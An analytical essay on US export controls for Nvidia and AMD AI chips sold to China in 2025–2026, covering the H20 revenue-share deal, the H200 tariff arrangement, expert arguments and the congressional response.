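Many critics objected more to the fee than to the sale of the chips. In *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), Chatham House doubted that the H20 would change much for Chinese AI but called the payment illogical, since taking 15 percent of the price does not make a dangerous chip safer. It feared that other companies would try to pay their way out of export controls. It also expected the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to be less willing to give up sales for security if Washington was taking a share of the revenue from American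 sales.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, said the deal told allies and China that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Gordon that political whim had replaced careful assessment of Chinese military power, which she called "ruinous for a functioning export control regime".

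Heim said on ChinaTalk that he did not think national security was "for sale". Miller did not make this objection there or in his comments to Fortune. He discussed what the chips would do for China and whether controls would weaken further, but not the fee.

Heim would have accepted H20 sales in return for a large enough security concession from China, but he said of this deal that "it's just money." The sum was also small. Schneider estimated demand at $10 billion to $15 billion, so the government's 15 percent share would have been $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion. He suggested spending it on drones for Taiwan or on more BIS staff to track smuggled chips.

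Governments weigh security against other interests, and a large enough benefit may justify a modest risk. That argument could support selling the H20, but it is weaker support for the fee, which gives the government a financial reason to approve the next sale. Bessent was already calling the deal "the model and the beta test" for other industries.

### The legal objections

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most US export licensing, also bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, cited both provisions when two House committees questioned him under oath on December 2, 2026, according to *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026).

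The administration could have argued that the H20, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, is not exported "from any State" if it goes to China without entering the United States. The statute would still apply, because it covers the license and not the chip's route. The administration could also have argued that the 15 percent was a condition of the sale rather than a charge for considering the application, or that Nvidia had offered it voluntarily. The claim that Nvidia volunteered is hard to reconcile with Trump's own account, in which he asked for the money before he would approve the sales.

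The companies also had little reason to sue an administration that could refuse their next license. But Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told investors a demand for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors that faced no such demand.

### What the companies paid

Nvidia did not pay the government any of the 15 percent. At the end of August 2025 it said that some Chinese customers had licenses but that it had not shipped any H20s under them. It described the 15 percent as an "expectation" that officials had expressed but not put into a regulation. Teter told the committees that Nvidia later shipped some chips, "which wasn't very much", and paid no share of the revenue. He had told the administration that Nvidia would not pay without a legal basis. Trump had presented the 15 percent as a settled bargain with Huang, so the two sides never agreed on whether Nvidia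 owed the money.

AMD was more accommodating. In December 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had licenses for some MI308 chips and was prepared to pay 15 percent if it shipped them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025). AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the fourth quarter of that year. The government's share would have been about $58 million, but it is unclear whether AMD paid it.

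The H20 deal barely tested the arguments about dependence because Nvidia sold too few chips to tie Chinese developers to its software or to add much to China's computing power.

### Miller's forecast

Miller told Gordon that Congress, the media and the bureaucracy would push back against the H20 decision, and that this pushback "will likely also discourage a further weakening of controls".

Miller had reason to expect it, because Congress had pressed for tougher controls under both Trump and Biden, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, had already criticized the deal. But Miller sounded less sure on ChinaTalk. He compared chips with Russia policy, where Congress had shelved a sanctions bill at Trump's request but a few Republican senators still seemed to have changed the president's thinking. He expected Trump to make more of his own decisions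 on chips, an issue he said had "no domestic constituency".

Industry offered little opposition either. Miller observed that Nvidia was lobbying loudly while the big US cloud companies said nothing, even though selling chips to China means more competition for them. Among AI developers, he could name only Anthropic as a vocal opponent. Heim said most of these companies stayed quiet because they depend on Nvidia for their own chips and don't want to anger Huang.

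At the same press conference, Trump also said he might allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Heim estimated that a chip cut back by as much as half would still be two or three times as good as Huawei's. Trump did not allow such a chip in 2025, but in December he cleared the H200, which is much stronger than the H20, so Miller's forecast had failed within four months.

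## December 2025 to December 2026: the H200, the 25 percent fee and the dispute over controls

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The change followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. It has about seven times the computing power of the H20 and about a fifth more memory bandwidth. Unlike the H20, it is also good at training models.

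### Which layer to control

In *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, a Washington Post article of December 10, Miller (2025) argued that controls on one layer of the AI supply chain hurt US companies in that layer but help those in the layer above. Limits on chipmaking tools reduce US toolmakers' sales but help US chip producers, because their Chinese competitors have worse equipment. Limits on chips reduce Nvidia's sales but help US cloud companies, because Alibaba and Huawei have less computing power to rent out. Selling the H200 to China therefore benefits Nvidia at the expense of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

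Miller had noticed this conflict in August, when he remarked that US cloud companies had been silent about the H20. In December he used it to argue against the sales.

Miller's argument challenges the administration's main justification. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wanted to sell as many chips as possible so that Nvidia would keep its share of the Chinese market. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later said in a BIS press release that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If Miller is right, the sales would strengthen one part of that ecosystem and weaken another, and the administration would have to show that the gain was larger than the loss.

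### The fee and the cloud profits

Trump pointed to the 25 percent fee as a benefit of the sales. Miller replied, without giving figures, that big technology companies often earn higher margins than that on AI cloud services, so the United States could lose more in cloud profits than it collected from the fee.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys 10,000 H200s at $30,000 each. The chips cost $300 million, and the US government's 25 percent fee comes to $75 million. The company rents out each chip for $15,000 a year over four years, which brings in $600 million. Assume a US cloud company serving the same customers would have kept 25 percent of that revenue, or $150 million, as profit. If every customer would otherwise have gone to a US company, the United States gives up $150 million in profit for a $75 million fee. The profit is larger than the fee, though both rates are 25 percent, because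 four years of rent come to twice the price of the chips.

If only half of the customers would have chosen a US company, the lost profit equals the fee. Suppose Nvidia also makes $180 million on the chips before the fee. The US cloud companies would have needed Nvidia chips to serve those customers too, so Nvidia also loses a US sale for each customer they lose. With both effects included, the United States loses money if more than about 55 percent of the customers would have gone to US companies.

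Miller's argument therefore depends on Chinese cloud companies taking a lot of business from American ones. US companies have little to lose inside China and more in markets such as Southeast Asia, but BIS's January 2026 rule still presumes that export licenses for Chinese companies' data centers abroad will be denied. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought this would protect US cloud companies from rivals that use US chips. But he also expected Chinese companies to build data centers abroad with Chinese chips, because they would need fewer of those chips at home once they had H200s. The threat to US cloud profits is therefore plausible but less direct than Miller's article suggests.

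### The GAIN AI Act

Miller also described a shift in Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving a sale of high-end AI chips to China, and allowed Congress to block the sale. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican close to Trump, introduced the Senate version, and Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democrat, supported it. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The White House lobbied against the GAIN AI Act and kept it out of the final law, but Miller wrote that it "could easily rise again". He also pointed to the SAFE Chips Act, a new bill from Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Chris Coons that would write chip controls into law.

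These efforts had got further than Miller expected because Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft had opposed Biden's AI diffusion rule less than a year earlier. Miller said the prospect of Chinese rivals with Nvidia's best chips had changed some companies' minds. But he also mentioned years of chip shortages, and the bill was meant to protect US buyers' access to chips, so Microsoft and Amazon could have supported it just to secure their own supply.

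### Collecting an export fee through an import tariff

To collect the 25 percent despite the legal limits on export taxes and license fees, the administration combined a BIS rule, released on January 13, 2026, with a Section 232 proclamation that Trump signed the next day.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth. The H200 is below both. The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. The tariff works on a China-bound H200 as follows:

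1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships it to the United States, where an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.
2. The chip is now an import, so the importer owes a 25 percent tariff on its value. On a $30,000 chip, that is $7,500.
3. Nvidia exports the tested chip to China under its license. US customs normally refunds most of the duty on goods that leave the country again, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

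The tariff hardly affects US buyers. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for US data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses. The technical limits are also very narrow and appear to target the H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* names the same two chips.

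This arrangement has firmer legal support than the 15 percent deal, under which Nvidia refused to pay without a legal basis. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls it a plausible workaround for the constitutional ban on export taxes. But the stated reason for the tariff fits these chips poorly. The Commerce Department had found that dependence on foreign chips threatened national security, and chips that pass through a US laboratory on their way to China do not increase that dependence.

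### Criticism of the January rule

The rule attaches many conditions to a license. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US order or divert factory capacity from US customers, and that the chips are not for military use. It must also describe how the buyer will screen its own cloud customers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received.

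McGuire called the policy "strategically incoherent". He argued that if officials applied the conditions strictly, they would block nearly all sales, because high-bandwidth memory was so scarce that almost any chip for China would use memory that a US buyer wanted. If they applied the conditions loosely, the rule would not address the security risks behind the controls. The likely buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The Commerce Department also had few ways to prove a certification false. McGuire preferred to ban all AI chip exports to China.

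Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing in CSIS's *Export Controls*, rejected the claim that H200s for China would come at the expense of US customers. Nvidia's newest chip, the Vera Rubin, uses a different TSMC process, different packaging and a newer kind of memory, so he saw no practical way to shift production between the two. His argument works for the Vera Rubin but not for Blackwell, the generation between them, which according to CNAS uses the same TSMC process and advanced packaging as the H200.

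The limit on quantity was also high. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to US customers, so China could buy 850,000. With AMD's chip included, the total was equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. McGuire put it at about a million. CNAS expected China itself to produce the equivalent of 390,000 in 2026. Miller had wanted fewer chips sold, but the rule allowed sales of nearly as many H200s as analysts had projected for the much weaker H20.

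### Arguments for loosening controls

In February 2026 a Brookings commentary defended the H200 decision. It argued that strict controls make sense if superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks, is only a few years away, because briefly delaying China could then give the United States a permanent lead, but that if AI progress is leveling off, controls mainly make US companies lose the Chinese market. In the commentary's view, progress had reached a plateau and models were becoming commodities, distinguished mostly by price.

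AI progress then sped up in 2026, which removes much of the support for that conclusion. Fast progress makes selling chips for training riskier, even though it does not prove that superintelligence is near. Miller's commercial argument also doesn't depend on superintelligence. If models were commodities, cheap computing power would matter more to customers, and Chinese cloud companies with H200s would be stronger competitors.

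In *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, a commentary republished by the Hudson Institute, Hsu called the denial of a single chip a "speed bump". He argued that a company can run a trained model on weaker chips if it has enough of them, and that China's main constraints are now electricity, data centers and the ability to operate large systems. He would focus controls on very large computing clusters, advanced training systems and military or surveillance uses.

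Washington cannot inspect or license a data center in China as it can one at home. It influences the size of a Chinese cluster mainly through the number of chips it lets China buy, so Hsu's proposal would still require chip controls. His point about electricity is also doubtful, because China generates more than twice as much as the United States, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Hsu is more convincing on deployment, because China can make steady use of weaker chips in factories and government offices, and export controls on the best processors do little to prevent that.

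Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, objects to the controls themselves. He argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that they push Chinese customers who are willing to buy US chips toward local suppliers and so help Beijing become self-sufficient. He denies that AI is a weapon or a race with a finish line, and he compares the controls with US limits on encryption in the 1990s, which the government gave up under pressure from business and civil society. The comparison is weak on one point because people could copy encryption software freely, while advanced chips need factories that China still struggles to build.

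Miller treated support from large US companies as a sign that the industry had recognized a threat to its business, while Mueller sees the same lobbying as an attempt to gain protection from foreign competition. Both descriptions can be accurate, but Miller's layer argument is open to Mueller's criticism, because higher profits for US cloud companies can also mean higher prices for their customers.

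### Beijing limits the sales

Mueller's argument implies that China would buy more US chips if Washington allowed it. Washington did allow it in 2026, but Beijing restricted the purchases. In January, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary, according to CNAS. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy 2026) notes that even Sacks said China was "rejecting" the chip. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May Nvidia had not sold them any H200s.

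The June Brookings commentary offered several reasons. Beijing was willing to accept weaker AI models for a time if that helped its chip industry, much as it had kept Visa and MasterCard out of its domestic market while China UnionPay grew. It had also seen Washington approve the H20, ban it and approve it again, and it did not want companies to rely on a chip they could lose. The commentary partly supports Mueller, since past controls had made US suppliers look unreliable. It also supports Miller's older point that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, and the events of 2026 cannot show how much each cause contributed.

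Some sales followed the commentary's claim that US companies were out of China's AI chip market. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the limit that CNAS calculated. If all the sales were H200s and customs valued them at the sale price, the tariff would have raised about $600 million.

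Far more H200s, about 600,000, were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne. Together they had about one and a half times the computing power CNAS expected China to produce in all of 2026, so Beijing could greatly increase the country's supply by approving the imports.

On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia also left them out of its forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The halt came during a brief change of leadership in which Huang, the main advocate of the sales, resigned and returned after 11 days. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according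 to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). US policy on the H200 had not changed, and Nvidia could still sell the chip with a license.

### Tighter controls in late 2026

While Beijing limited direct imports, Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba kept using Nvidia chips by renting them from data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The June Brookings commentary argued that this use was too small to show that China depended on US chips. Smugglers also moved chips through other countries, and the Chip Security Act, then before Congress, was meant to address this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that the bill would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorized places. This would help against smuggling but not against remote access.

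A rule that took effect on November 19 extends chip controls to remote access. It requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Officials now have to consider who uses the chips as well as where they are.

Skepticism in Congress about easing the controls was bipartisan and hardening, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China*. In July lawmakers added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the defense bill, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften it, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. In November Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China could use.

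On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would cover only that more powerful generation, so the H200 would remain available case by case. Congress had not yet passed the package.

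### Testing Miller's August forecast

In August 2025, Miller correctly predicted that many people would object, but he overestimated how much their opposition would constrain Trump. Trump still allowed the H200, and BIS eased its license policy in January 2026. Miller's less confident remarks on ChinaTalk, where he expected Trump to make more of the decisions himself, were closer to what happened.

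The forecast was more accurate on Blackwell. By early December 2026, Trump had still not allowed sales of the weakened version he had suggested. Opposition in Congress may have contributed, but Beijing's reluctance to buy even the H200 also made a Blackwell sale less urgent. Miller's December prediction about Congress has been more accurate than his August one. The new bill differs from the GAIN AI Act, but Banks again led the effort, and this time the chip limits were still in the defense package as it neared a vote.
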